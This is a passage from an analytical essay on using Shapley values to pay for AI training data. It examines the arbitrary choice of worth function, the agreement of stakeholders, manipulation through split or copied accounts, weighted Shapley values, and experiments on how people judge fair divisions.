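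An honest valuer must also choose from the same list of worth functions without a rule for doing so. This problem is more common than cheating, and detecting cheating would not solve it.

### The argument from agreement

Diehl and Wilson conclude that the axioms "only gain practical legitimacy through stakeholder agreement", particularly on how to define and score counterfactual outcomes. They state this in one sentence, with little defense. Their argument seems to be as follows.

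1. The axioms determine shares only after someone has supplied a worth function.
2. For training data, several worth functions are equally defensible and produce very different shares.
3. People have no reason to accept shares that depend on a choice nobody has justified to them.
4. Only the agreement of the people affected can justify that choice.

The point about the axioms is a mathematical fact, and the experiments support the point about training data, at least for some data sets. The claim that only agreement will do is weaker. A coin toss between two equally defensible worth functions is arbitrary but favours nobody. In the royalty case the parties never agreed, but the judges heard all of them and gave reasons, and a court could review their decision. A defender of Diehl and Wilson could reply that someone still has to decide which worth functions to toss between, or appoint the judges.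 This reply requires agreement only on the procedure, which is a more plausible requirement but a much weaker one than agreement on each counterfactual.

#### When the counterfactuals are facts

An airline that disputes a correct estimate of the cost of a shorter runway is wrong, and its refusal to agree does not make the landing charges unfair. One might expect the same for data, because the score that a given program gets after training on 80 given records is a fact, and for a simple model a computer can calculate it in seconds.

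However, 80 people acting alone might have used a different program, or given up. Someone has to decide which question to ask before the facts can be used to answer it. This is the best reply to the runway example, because an engineer could not have decided who counted as a player there.

An argument can show without a vote, though, that some versions of the question are better than others. If the people are dividing revenue, a coalition's worth should be the revenue it could have earned, which is why Diehl and Wilson see promise in modelling revenue. A model trained on three records would sell for nothing, which is a good reason for some cut-off but doesn't settle whether it should be 30 records or 300. Agreement matters for whatever such arguments leave open. That may be very little for a runway, but it is a great deal for generative AI, where the revenue of a partial coalition is guesswork.

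#### Agreement between unequals

A photographer who needs a platform to reach customers may accept any terms. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells both creators' work and AI images trained on it. When the platform does not pay for training data, creators give up their data as a condition of taking part. They agreed in the sense that they could have left, but few people would say this makes the terms fair.

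Diehl and Wilson can answer that they treat agreement as necessary, not sufficient, so a bad agreement is no counterexample. That is correct, but other conditions, such as good information and a real option to refuse, are then needed to rule out bad agreements. Collective bargaining could help to meet those conditions. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) cites a July 2026 announcement by SOCAN, a Canadian society that collects royalties for music creators, of a collaboration with the company Musical AI on attribution and payment.

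Equal power would not remove the conflict. Among the worth functions in the table, A and C both receive the most when single owners and pairs are assigned zero worth, while B receives the most with square roots. A majority vote would therefore give each owner $30, which is $16.67 less for B than under the original scores. Requiring unanimity would give each owner a veto, which would most help the owner who can most easily wait. Once owners can calculate what they would receive under each worth function, they are negotiating over money when they discuss counterfactuals.

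It is also hard to say who must agree. In the model by Luo and colleagues, requiring compensation leaves both creators better off. The platform then raises the price of creators' work, sells more AI images and keeps the weaker creator only as a supplier of data, and consumers are worse off. An agreement between the creators and the platform could therefore satisfy all of them at consumers' expense.

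Paying by contribution adds a further conflict between creators. If they split the AI revenue equally, a creator who has lost all other sales can afford to stay. If the platform instead pays each creator according to how much their work improves the AI, a creator whose data help only a little may earn too little to stay.

#### Agreement that nobody gave

Developers cannot consult everyone whose work is in a large training set. They could instead ask what reasonable people would have agreed to without knowing which data were theirs. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticized this kind of argument, saying that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all and so cannot bind people the way their own promises do.

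Every row of the table pays out $90, so someone with an equal chance of being A, B or C expects $30 under every worth function. They have no reason to prefer one unless they dislike risk, in which case they will choose the row that pays $30 for certain. Because of efficiency, the same holds for any number of owners and any worth functions with the same total. People who do not know their own position either have no preference among the worth functions or prefer equal division, so their imagined agreement does not support paying by contribution.

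A defender could point out that the total is not fixed, because better payments may attract better data. *Market Design for AI* (2026) similarly criticizes data valuation for dividing the credit for a fixed data set and ignoring the production of new data. People who took this into account might well choose to reward contribution. But their reason would then be the effect on the supply of data, which someone could give directly without imagining an agreement.

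Hypothetical agreement is better for ruling out worth functions than for choosing one. Nobody who did not know their own position would accept a worth function that the valuer had picked to benefit a friend. But this does not help an honest valuer decide which function to use.

#### Agreeing on the money instead

If agreement makes a division legitimate, people could agree on the amounts and ignore the axioms. Sydvatten's members did roughly that when they divided costs by population, and so do labels and AI companies when they settle on a fee for a catalogue. On this view, the Shapley value is at most a suggestion to the parties.

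The best argument for relying on the axioms is that people often have to agree on a rule before they know what there is to divide. A company that answers millions of questions a day cannot negotiate each payment with each publisher. The parties can instead agree once on a worth function and use the Shapley formula to calculate the payments. The axioms give them a reason to trust the formula. They also limit the valuer, who can shift money by changing the worth function but not the formula.

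This answer works for repeated payments but is weaker for a single payment. It also requires people to accept the axioms, and some may not. A photographer who thinks all contributors should be paid equally has no reason to care how the valuer treats small coalitions.

### Ranges, standards and rules fixed in advance

Publishing a range of values instead of a single figure would show which payments are in doubt. The worth functions in the table give A between $26.67 and $30, but C anything from $10.57 to $30. Diehl and Wilson suggest that the methods a cheat would use to search for extreme payouts could also reveal unstable valuations. Tamine and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of how far the worth function can shift before the ranking of the data changes, and they advise against relying on the values when a small shift would change the ranking.

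Such a range has to cover the choice of worth function. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) usefully estimates how much a provider's value would vary if the provider supplied a different sample of data, but it keeps the worth function fixed.

A range also does not determine what to pay. The valuer could average the four rows of the table, which would give C $19.73. By linearity, that is the Shapley value of the average of the four worth functions, so averaging amounts to choosing another worth function. Adding a fifth row would change the answer, and somebody has to decide which rows to include.

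*A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) proposes that every valuation come with a published card stating its intended use, design choices and performance. It also questions whether data values are suitable for setting market prices. Diehl and Wilson doubt that disclosure is enough if the valuer can still choose any worth function, and suggest that regulators or the parties themselves should limit the choice. A standard could require, for example, that every valuation of credit data use the same test set and the same cost for a wrongly accepted loan. This would stop valuers from picking a worth function for the result it gives, but owners of unusual data would have good reason to lobby over the choice of test set.

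Fixing the worth function before anyone calculates a value would prevent a search for a function that gives favourable results. Diehl and Wilson suggest keeping a traceable record of how the valuer built the worth function, which would let outsiders check that it had not changed. But the right score may change with the model's purpose. For example, a developer may start by valuing helpful answers and later care more about harmless ones.

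Setting the rules in advance also does not stop a valuer who can predict their effects from favouring someone. Raising the cut-off tends to make payouts more equal, so a valuer who expects a friend's data to score below average can propose a high cut-off before training any models and give a respectable reason for it.

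## Contributors who split, merge or copy themselves

Contributors can change the payouts by changing the list of players, just as a valuer can by changing the worth function. Under the symmetry axiom, every player counts as one unit, including a second account held by the same person.

Suppose two sellers hold identical data, one copy is as useful to the buyer as two, and the buyer pays 1 in total. The Shapley value gives each seller 1/2. If one seller opens a second account and submits the data again, there are three interchangeable players. By symmetry their shares are equal, and by efficiency the shares add up to 1, so each account gets 1/3 and the seller with two accounts collects 2/3. With k accounts, that seller collects k/(k+1), which is 9/10 for nine accounts.

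Every rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency gives the same result, with or without linearity. The null-player property doesn't apply, because the second account adds 1 whenever it arrives first. Equal thirds would be hard to fault if three strangers had each collected the data, and the worth function is the same in that case because it doesn't record who owns each account.

### Rules that resist copying

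Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that copying never lowers a player's total Shapley payment under two conditions. A player must add no more to a coalition than to any smaller coalition within it, and a copy must add nothing to a coalition that already has the original. In their example, a player adds 3 when alone, 2 after one other player has joined and 1 after two have, so its Shapley value, the average over all orders of joining, is 2. Entering twice raises its total to 2.33, and further copies push the total towards 3, the amount the player adds alone. The total rises because only the first copy to join adds anything, and the first copy tends to join earlier when there are more copies.

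The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out do not reward copying under these conditions. Han and colleagues also designed a "Robust Shapley value" that puts less weight on small coalitions. The table shows each rule applied to the two sellers.

| Rule | Each seller before | Copier's two accounts | Other seller | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
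| Robust Shapley | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three resistant rules have to give up efficiency, because symmetry and efficiency together are enough to produce the 2/3. Scaling the Banzhaf payments up to the full budget would bring the 2/3 back. These rules also protect the buyer better than the honest seller, whose payment falls further under Banzhaf than under Shapley. Under Banzhaf, a seller can hurt a rival by making one free copy.

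Copying can also stop being profitable if the buyer is a player. Suppose no coalition is worth anything without the developer who trains the model. The developer gets 2/3 and each of the two sellers gets 1/6. If one seller enters twice, the developer gets 3/4, the copier's two accounts still get 1/6 between them, and the other seller gets 1/12. A third account would cut the copier's total to 3/20. Han and colleagues' theorem does not cover this game, because a seller adds more once the developer is present. The developer gains from the extra accounts just as the left-glove owner gained from a second right glove.

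### Splitting and merging without copying

A supplier can also gain by dividing its data among several accounts without duplicating anything. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give the example of two suppliers whose data are worth 1 together and nothing apart. Each gets 1/2. If one of them divides its data between two accounts and the model needs both halves, there are three indispensable players, and the divided supplier gets 2/3. Each further account adds less than the one before, so a fee per account would limit the splitting. With a fee of 0.06 for each extra account, the supplier would stop at three accounts.

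Splitting can also reduce a player's share. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) describes a player whose share of the voting power falls from 1/2 to 1/6 after splitting into five. This happens, for example, if two parties have five votes each and a motion needs six. Neither party can win without the other, but if one splits into five parties with one vote each, the other needs only one of the five to pass the motion.

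Merging can also raise or lower the players' joint share. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, consider four identical players who earn 1 alone, 3 as a pair, 6 as a trio and 9 together. Two who merge raise their joint Shapley share from 4.50 to 4.67. With three identical players who earn 1 alone, 2 as a pair and 6 together, two who merge cut their joint share from 4 to 3.50.

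Knudsen and Østerdal also proved that no rule can prevent both gains from merging and gains from splitting if it pays out the whole worth and ignores players' names. A rule that prevented both would have to pay merged players exactly the sum of their separate shares.

If players 1 and 2 merge, they form a bloc that earns 4 next to a player who earns 2. Merging two of three identical players who earn 2 each, 4 in pairs and 6 together would give the same two-player game. Those three would get 2 each, so player 3 must get 2, and players 1 and 2, who are interchangeable, must also get 2 each. If players 2 and 3 merge instead, they form a bloc that earns 3 next to a player who earns 1. Merging three of four identical players who earn 1 each, 2 in pairs, 3 in threes and 6 together would give the same game. Those four would get 1.50 each, so player 1 must get 1.50, which contradicts the 2 required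 by the first merger.

The proof uses neither linearity nor the null-player property, so replacing the Shapley value with another efficient rule cannot solve the problem. The solution is to add information about who the players are.

### Counting records instead of owners

One approach is to make the unit so small that nobody can divide it. But many schemes for valuing data count each owner as one player. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that an owner can then gain by dividing its data among subsidiaries, a tactic they call a "shell company attack". The owner gains on average if all the data come from the same source, each extra record adds less value than the one before, and this decline in added value gradually slows.

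A further axiom, *faithfulness*, requires that an owner's payment not depend on how the others group their data. The only rule that satisfies it together with group versions of the usual four axioms pays each owner the sum of the Shapley values of its individual records.

If one owner's data stay whole and everyone else's are split into single records, faithfulness keeps the whole owner's payment the same. It also gives each single record the payment it would get if everyone's data were split, which is its ordinary Shapley value. By efficiency, the whole owner gets the rest, which is the sum of the values of its own records.

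Treating each record as a separate player removes any gain from splitting, much as counting each dollar of debt stops creditors from gaining by dividing a loan. It does not remove the gain from copying, because a copied record is a new player. The method also needs an obvious smallest unit. A patient's record is one, but the owner of a news archive could count articles, paragraphs or words, and the choice might change the payments.

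### Shifting credit within a group

The Shapley value better resists manipulations that change the figures but not the list of players. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, discuss a company that advertises through search, display and email. The managers of search and email want more combined credit. Suppose 12 points of their joint score come from follow-up emails that searches trigger, and they credit all 12 to email. The scores of email alone and of email with display each rise by 12, and every other score stays the same. Email's Shapley value rises by 6 and search's falls by 6, so the pair gains nothing.

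The pair does gain if the change alters how much display appears to add. If the managers credit email alone with 12 more points but leave the score for email with display unchanged, display appears to add 12 fewer points to email. The pair's total then rises by 2 points, and display loses 2.

Basteck and Huettner proved that, unless there are exactly two players, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and two conditions on manipulation. These are that a coalition cannot gain by moving worth around internally, as in the first case, or by understating its own worth. This is another way to derive the formula without assuming linearity. The nucleolus meets every condition except the one about moving worth internally. Equal division is the only symmetric and efficient rule that also resists the manipulation in the second case, because it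 ignores every figure except the total.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of players, so it doesn't protect against contributors who copy or split themselves. Its conditions are most useful when everyone knows who the contributors are but some of them control the accounts.

### Unequal players counted as equals

Counting each player once can also be unfair when nobody is cheating. Suppose towns of 20,000 and 10,000 people save $30 million by sharing a waterworks, and neither can save anything without the other. The symmetry axiom gives each town $15 million, which is $750 per resident in the large town and $1,500 in the small one. Dividing the savings by population gives them $20 million and $10 million, or $1,000 per resident in both. The same problem arose in the Swedish study, which merged eighteen municipalities into six players of very different sizes.

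*Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) presents the Shapley value as an alternative to rules that take weights from outside, because its weights come from what people contribute. The two towns show a limit to this argument. Each town adds nothing alone and $30 million when it joins the other, whatever their populations. The equal split therefore depends on a decision to count each town once, and that decision also comes from outside the worth function.

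*Weighted Shapley values* make the decision explicit. They give each player a positive weight and divide each dividend among the players it requires, in proportion to their weights. *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026) gives an example in which a dividend of 60 requires players 1 and 2, and a dividend of 30 requires players 2 and 3. The ordinary Shapley value gives the three players 30, 45 and 15. If player 2 has twice the weight of each of the others, the shares are 20, 60 and 10.

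Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet axiomatized these rules in 1987. They replaced symmetry with a condition on partners who are useful only as a complete group. These partners must divide their combined share as they would divide the same sum if they had earned it by themselves.

With weights of 2 and 1, the towns get $20 million and $10 million. Treating the large town as two districts of 10,000 people, both indispensable, gives the same result. Population weights therefore change the unit of equal treatment from councils to people, rather than measuring a contribution that symmetry leaves out.

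A larger weight can reduce a player's payoff. Haeringer (1998), in *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value*, notes that economists have known since 1968 that the weights cannot represent bargaining power. In the example of the two sellers of identical data, each seller's data are worth 1 alone and the pair's are also worth 1, so the pair has a dividend of −1. With weights of 3 and 1, the heavier seller bears three quarters of that loss and gets 1/4, while the lighter one gets 3/4.

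*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* explains that players with larger weights tend to arrive later in the arrival orders. Arriving later increases a player's share when the venture needs everybody, but reduces it when contributions overlap.

For copies, a fixed order of priority works better than weights. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* averages only over orders in which a source arrives before anything derived from it. The original seller then gets the whole payment, however many copies there are. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* allows priorities of different strengths, because a strict order can depend on trivial differences. It gives the example of the NeurIPS 2026 conference, which treats papers from before 1 March as earlier work and later ones as concurrent, even if they appeared a day apart.

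### Who sets the weights

Without symmetry, Weber's theorem allows any weighted average over arrival orders. For the two towns, the large town's share could then be anything from nothing to the whole $30 million.

Ertemel (2026), in *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences*, says the weights may represent bargaining strength, entitlement or institutional standing, each of which could produce different weights for the same towns. Ertemel also shows how to recover one evaluator's weights by having the evaluator compare the large town's position with a chance of receiving the whole saving. If a two-thirds chance seems equally good, the weights are 2 to 1.

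Consistent comparisons between pairs determine all the weights. For example, if one position is worth twice a second, and the second is worth three times a third, the first must be worth six times the third. Checking for consistency helps catch careless weights. But two evaluators can both be consistent and still disagree if one counts towns and the other counts residents.

Population is easier to defend in public as a ground than trust in a data supplier, because anyone can check a census, while trust is much harder to document. Sydvatten's members did divide their costs by population. The two priority-based papers acknowledge that information about trust is often missing, and recommend varying a weight to see how much the payments change. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* treats the balance between kinds of priority as the evaluator's preference, and so reports a family of valuations,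 which is honest but doesn't settle the single amount a supplier must be paid.

Changing the worth function can have the same effect as changing the weights. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* describes a worth function that credits only the first publisher of a fact. This function preserves all the axioms, but choosing it involves the same judgement about who deserves credit as dropping symmetry to favour that publisher.

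### Settling identity before dividing the money

A defender of the Shapley value can reply that identity is a factual or legal matter to settle before anyone applies the rule. The axioms assume a fixed list of players, so when a seller opens a false account, the fault lies in the list rather than the formula. Burnat and Davidson prove that exact Shapley payments to reported accounts cannot rule out gains from using false names. They take a similar view of this theorem, calling it "a boundary result, not a rejection of Shapley".

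They propose grouping submissions that appear to belong together, removing duplicates and counting each group as one player. They tested this on eight simulated suppliers with 60 examples each. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a supplier who duplicated data across three accounts got 1.74 times the honest payment. Grouping nearly identical examples reduced this to 0.96 times.

The grouping had no effect on a supplier who divided its data among three accounts without copying, and the supplier still got about 1.6 times the honest payment. The pieces did not resemble each other, so only evidence about ownership, such as linked accounts or identity checks, could have connected them. A looser similarity test raised the supplier's payment to 1.84 times the honest payment, because it also grouped independent suppliers.

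Even correct grouping doesn't stop one of two sellers with identical data from gaining by copying itself. All three accounts fall into one group, and if accounts within the group share equally, the copier again gets 2/3. To prevent this, a market operator has to know that two of the accounts have the same owner.

If the operator does know, the defence works against false accounts but is weaker against real changes in who is needed. For example, a supplier could sign a contract that makes its data unusable without a friend's approval. The friend is a real person, and there are now three indispensable players instead of two, so the supplier and friend together get 2/3 instead of 1/2. An arbiter can refuse to count the friend only by deciding that a power to obstruct is not a contribution. The landlord's permission to use the cornfield raised the same question.

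Legal facts also do not determine which legal unit should count as a player. Lichtman's painting firm could be one player or three without anyone lying. Suppose three towns of 10,000 people are all needed for the $30 million saving, so each gets $10 million. If two of them merge, the new town gets $15 million instead of $20 million, although its residents and pipes are the same. Even if the merger is legally valid, whether it should cost each of those residents $250 depends on whether the saving belongs to towns or to the people who live in them.

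## What people choose when they divide the money

Researchers can ask people who don't live in the towns whether a saving belongs to the towns or to their residents. In several experiments, people saw what every coalition could earn and then divided the total among others. They had nothing to gain from any particular division, so their choices are closer to an arbiter's view than those of the players in the Swedish water game, who kept whatever they saved.

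### Students at Brown University

*Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen 2020; journal version 2022) is the fullest test. Between 2013 and 2018, 286 people at Brown University each divided money among three recipients in seven games. No recipient could earn anything alone.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, recipients answered quiz questions to win objects such as a bicycle frame or a wheel, which had value only when combined with other recipients' objects. In the second, the experimenters handed out the same objects at random. In both, they picked one decision at random and paid the recipients what it gave them. In the third, the recipients were imaginary musicians who could play as a duo or a trio, and every amount was ten times larger.

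In one of the musicians' games, the trio earns $900 and the three duos earn $800, $600 and $400. The Shapley value gives the musicians $400, $300 and $200. On average, people gave them $374, $296 and $231, which is between the Shapley value and equal shares.

Efficiency held automatically, because the dividers had to hand out the whole sum. Symmetry held well on average. Among people who divided a game unequally, between 57 and 90 percent, depending on the game and version, gave interchangeable recipients the same amount to within a dollar (ten dollars for the musicians). These figures somewhat overstate how well symmetry held, because de Clippel and Rozen had already excluded 12 people who split a fully symmetric game unequally.

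One test of additivity used two games that differ only in how much the full group earns. In both, the first recipient can earn $40 with either of the others, who earn nothing as a pair. All three together earn $40 in one game and $70 in the other. Earning the extra $30 takes all three recipients, so additivity and symmetry together require each share to rise by $10. In the quiz version, the average shares rose from $17.70, $11.42 and $10.88 to $27.71, $21.57 and $20.72. Across this test and a similar one, average shares were consistent with additivity in 15 of 18 comparisons. Individual choices followed the rule much less closely. Leaving aside people who split the money equally in both games, only 55 added exactly $10 to every share.

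Most dividers violated the null-player property. In the game that tested it, two recipients earn $60 together, and the third adds nothing to any coalition. In the quiz version, 35 percent of dividers gave the third recipient nothing, compared with 30 percent in the random version and 27 percent in the musicians' version.

### Three ways to treat the third worker

To make the alternatives easy to compare, the table uses the same game with $90, which two workers earn together but not apart, and to which a third adds nothing. The last three rows show the Brown averages, scaled to $90 from $60 or $600, with the amounts for the two productive recipients averaged.

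| Division | Each of the two workers | Third worker |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $45 | $0 |
| Equal division | $30 | $30 |
| Even mixture of the two | $37.50 | $15 |
| Solidarity value | $35 | $20 |
| Brown, quiz | $36.50 | $17.01 |
| Brown, random objects | $35.25 | $19.50 |
| Brown, musicians | $37.84 | $14.32 |

The mixtures are called *egalitarian Shapley values*. Under each one, a person receives a fixed fraction α of their Shapley value plus a fraction 1 − α of an equal share. This is the same as giving everyone their Shapley value, taxing it at a flat rate of 1 − α, and sharing the proceeds equally. At a rate of one half, the two workers pay $22.50 each and all three people get $15 back.

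De Clippel and Rozen show why this family fits their data. In a three-player game where nobody earns anything alone, the total is the sum of one dividend for each pair of players and one for all three together. Symmetry and efficiency require the three-player dividend to be split equally. For a pair's dividend, they leave open only the fraction that goes to the third player, and additivity combined with symmetry makes that fraction the same for every pair. Without the null-player property, this fraction is therefore the only thing left to choose. Zero gives the Shapley value, and one third gives equal division.

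The estimated weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 in both the quiz and random versions and 0.61 for the musicians. With this single weight, the mixture accounted for more than 97 percent of the variation in average shares in each version. But individuals varied widely. When de Clippel and Rozen sorted people from the quiz version by the nearest of four weights, about 38 percent were closest to equal division, 27 percent to a weight of one third, 24 percent to two thirds and 5 percent to the Shapley value.

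For larger groups, or when people can earn money alone, those three axioms allow more rules. André Casajus and Frank Huettner singled out the egalitarian Shapley values in 2013 by adding two requirements. Someone who adds at least as much as another person to every coalition must get at least as much, and someone who adds nothing must not be made to pay when the group has something to share.

The *solidarity value*, which Andrzej Nowak and Tadeusz Radzik proposed in 1994, shares credit at each step of the arrival order by giving the newcomer the average of what each member of the group, including the newcomer, adds to it. When the third worker arrives last, the other two each add $90 and the third adds nothing, so the third worker gets $60. This happens in one-third of the orders, and the third worker gets nothing in the rest, so the average is the $20 in the table.

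Nowak and Radzik kept efficiency, symmetry and additivity but changed the definition of a player who should get nothing. Under their axiom, a player gets nothing if the members' average contribution is zero in every coalition that includes the player. The third worker does not meet this condition, because the members' average contribution in the full group is $60.

In the Brown games, where three people earn nothing alone, the solidarity value is exactly one third of the Shapley value plus two thirds of equal division. That one third is close to the weight of 0.37, so the data cannot show whether people were mixing two principles or following the solidarity value. The two rules differ when people can earn money alone. Suppose one person earns $60 alone but only $3 with a second, and a third adds nothing to any group. The solidarity value charges the third person $1 even though the group has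 $3 to share, which violates the second of Casajus and Huettner's requirements.

### When people can earn something alone

d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, gave single players something to earn. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and after removing hasty or nonsensical answers had 75 participants in one experiment and 74 in another. Each participant divided 60 gold pieces among three fictional friends playing a video game, in 11 games in the first experiment and 17 in the second.

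In one game, Alice can earn 20 alone, and Bob and Charlie 5 each. Alice and Bob can earn 60 together, Alice and Charlie 30, Bob and Charlie 45, and all three 60. The Shapley value gives Alice and Bob 25 each and Charlie 10. Bob earns less alone than Alice, but he adds 30 to what the other two can earn together, while Alice adds only 15. In this game and others like it, most participants chose something between equal shares and giving everything to Alice. They rewarded what a person could earn alone and largely ignored what Bob added to the others.

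| Axiom | de Clippel and Rozen | d'Eon and Larson |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Required by the task | Required by the task |
| Symmetry | 57–90% of unequal divisions | 87% of divisions |
| Null-player property | 27–35% of people | 11% of divisions |
| Additivity | 15 of 18 comparisons of averages | 58% of individual comparisons |

The additivity figures measure different things, and the second gives less support for additivity than it seems to. d'Eon and Larson compared games that differed only in adding 5 to what each friend could earn alone. This change adds nothing to the total being divided and treats everyone alike, so additivity, symmetry and efficiency together require the division to stay the same. It did in 258 of 444 comparisons, but in 182 of those the money was divided equally. Of the other 262 comparisons, the division stayed the same in 76, or 29 percent.

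People who divide partly in proportion to solo earnings would fail this test, because giving everyone an extra 5 changes Alice's solo earnings from four times Bob's to two and a half times. The Brown games could not show whether people divide this way, because everyone's solo earnings were zero.

d'Eon and Larson also tried to fit each participant with a rule from a broader family that includes the egalitarian Shapley values and the solidarity value. Even when they allowed the shares in a game to miss by 10 gold pieces in total, such rules described only 40 percent of participants, most of whom had divided every game equally.

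The divisions satisfied weaker conditions more often. The first of Casajus and Huettner's requirements held in 89 percent of divisions in one experiment and 96 percent in the other. People therefore agreed fairly well on who should get more, but much less on how much more. One participant remarked that players of such games usually split their loot evenly, whatever each contributed. D'Eon and Larson suggest that people might answer differently if the scenario were a merger between companies or a division of losses.

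### Measuring the distance from the Shapley value

*A Non-Parametric Approach to Testing the Axioms of the Shapley Value* (Aguiar, Pongou and Tondji, 2017) gives a way to measure how far a division departs from an axiom, which a pass rate doesn't show. The measure needs only one worth function and one division. Their study had no participants, but they suggest applying the measure to the Brown data.

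Suppose an employer pays the two productive workers $50 and $30, pays the third $4 and wastes the remaining $6. The measure sums the squared differences from the Shapley shares of $45, $45 and $0, which gives 25 + 225 + 16 = 266. It then divides that total among three axioms in successive steps.

1. Averaging the pay of interchangeable workers gives $40, $40 and $4. The squared changes come to 200, which measures the breach of symmetry.
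2. Sharing the wasted $6 equally gives $42, $42 and $6. These changes come to 12, the breach of efficiency.
3. Moving from there to the Shapley value accounts for the remaining 54, the breach of marginality, the condition that a person's share depends only on that person's own contributions.

Three quarters of the departure in this case comes from treating equal players unequally. For the average division in the quiz version of the null-player game, nearly all of it comes from violating marginality.

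The order of the steps can change how a departure from the Shapley value is attributed. An earlier version, *Measuring and Decomposing the Distance to the Shapley Wage Function* (Aguiar, Pongou and Tondji, 2016), lets an observer put either symmetry or marginality first.

*An Index of Unfairness* (Aguiar, Pongou and colleagues, 2018) measures unfairness as the distance from the Shapley division, which it treats as "defining the fair distribution". This assumes that the Shapley division is fair, which the experiments put in doubt. Equal division of the $90 scores 1,350. Giving one productive worker $60, the other $30 and the third nothing scores only 450, so by this index an employer who plays favourites is fairer than one who treats all three alike. Few of the Brown students would agree. The index is useful for finding where a division differs from the Shapley value, but it cannot show which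 of the two is fairer.

### Should someone who adds nothing be paid?

The usual examples in favour of paying the third worker often involve someone who does contribute. A firm may hire a third worker in case one of the others falls ill. If nobody does, the third worker adds nothing that day, but a worth function drawn up that morning would have included the value of having a substitute. The right response in that case is to correct the worth function and keep the axiom.

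The harder case is a person who could not have added anything under any forecast, perhaps because of a disability, or because their only skill is one nobody wants this year. The best argument for paying them is that the two productive workers did not earn everything that makes their own work valuable, since they did not create the demand for it and each would earn nothing without the other. An egalitarian Shapley value then works like insurance, with people whose skills turn out to be useful paying for people whose skills do not.

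This is a good argument for some redistribution, but it doesn't show that the money should come from these two workers. As with the three partners, taxes can meet the need instead and would spread the cost across many more people.

Paying the third person out of the group's earnings also creates two practical problems. The two workers can earn $90 without the third, so any payment to the third puts the division outside the core, and the two could do better by leaving. Paying for membership also rewards people for inventing members. If the two workers start alone, the even mixture gives them $45 each. If one of them registers an empty account, that person gets $52.50 across both accounts and the honest worker's share drops to $37.50. Under the Shapley value, the empty account would get nothing and each worker would still get $45.

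These problems matter little in a family or a small cooperative, where everyone knows who belongs and few would leave over $15. They are serious for a marketplace that pays thousands of data suppliers, and the null-player property is much easier to defend there. The Brown students and the Mechanical Turk workers divided money among three people already named as members, so their generosity is poor evidence of how people would divide money in a group that anyone can join.

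### Students who bargain for themselves

*Fair shares?* (Gu, Lord and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which the people dividing the money did have roles to defend. The participants were 92 groups of three students in Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, mostly in planning and related subjects. Each student played a developer who owned one of three neighbouring plots. Two developers could earn 300, 350 or 400 million by building together, depending on the pair, and all three could earn 900 million. The Shapley value gives the three developers 275, 300 and 325 million.

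No group chose exactly those figures. Fifty-nine groups split the money equally, and 26 chose shares in the same order as the Shapley value, with the weakest developer getting least and the strongest most. The other seven had different outcomes, including pairs and failures to agree. Equal division was clearly the most common choice in the Netherlands and Belgium. Unequal shares in the Shapley order were slightly more common than equal division in Norway and much more common in the United Kingdom.

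This is a weak test, because the equal share differs from the Shapley value by at most 25 million out of 300 million, and the students earned no real money. Gu and colleagues suggest that equal division may be unstable because it leaves some players with unanswered objections. But they also show that equal division is in the core of this game, so no pair of players could gain by leaving.

In a questionnaire afterwards, all but five of the players who had agreed on a three-way division said it was fair. Most of the weakest developers who had accepted less than 300 million said that the others contributed more. Students who had split equally were just as content, so the players' acceptance of a division does not show that either rule is fair.

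### Whether popular judgement is evidence

The case for each axiom is that a reasonable person would accept it, so it matters if most people reject one in a simple case. A defender of the axioms might object that people also make mistakes about probability and nobody changes the mathematics to suit them, but the comparison fails because the axioms are not theorems.

Error is a plausible explanation for violations of additivity. Few people would notice that two tables of seven numbers differ in a way that shouldn't change anyone's share, and some might revise their answers if someone pointed it out. Error is a much less plausible explanation for violations of the null-player property. In the Brown game, the table showed that two people earned $60 together and that every pair including the third earned nothing. The dividers hardly needed to calculate anything, yet about two thirds or more still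 paid the third person.

The judgements are not very steady evidence, though. Changing the story from electronic baskets to musicians raised the weight on the Shapley value by about two thirds, even though every ratio in the worth functions stayed the same. De Clippel and Rozen compare this to attitudes to risk, which also vary with the setting. The comparison is a fair defence if a musician's ability to draw an audience deserves more reward than a basket of objects. But people treated baskets won in a quiz almost exactly like baskets handed out at random, which is hard to explain if they were rewarding people for what they deserved. They may have ignored the quiz because they knew nothing about how hard it was.

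Some dividers seem to have chosen for convenience. In the quiz version, 28 of the 84 split the money exactly equally in every game whose total was divisible by three. In a game with a total of $40, which is not divisible by three, one of these 28 gave all of it to a single recipient. Studying economics or a related subject was associated with a weight on the Shapley value about 0.2 higher, but only among people aged 20 or over. De Clippel and Rozen suspect that the coursework is the reason.

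The experiments give fairly strong evidence that ordinary ideas of fairness include equal treatment of interchangeable people and allow payment for membership as well as contribution. They don't help much in deciding how large the payment for membership should be, because the weight given to membership varied so much between people and stories.

The findings are more useful as a guide to what people will accept. A firm that paid one of three colleagues nothing should expect complaints, including from people with nothing at stake. But Diehl and Wilson think the axioms need the agreement of the people affected, and approval from outsiders does not provide it. The musicians in the story might have made their own bargain, and nobody would have a right to overturn it just because most students in a survey would have shared the money differently.

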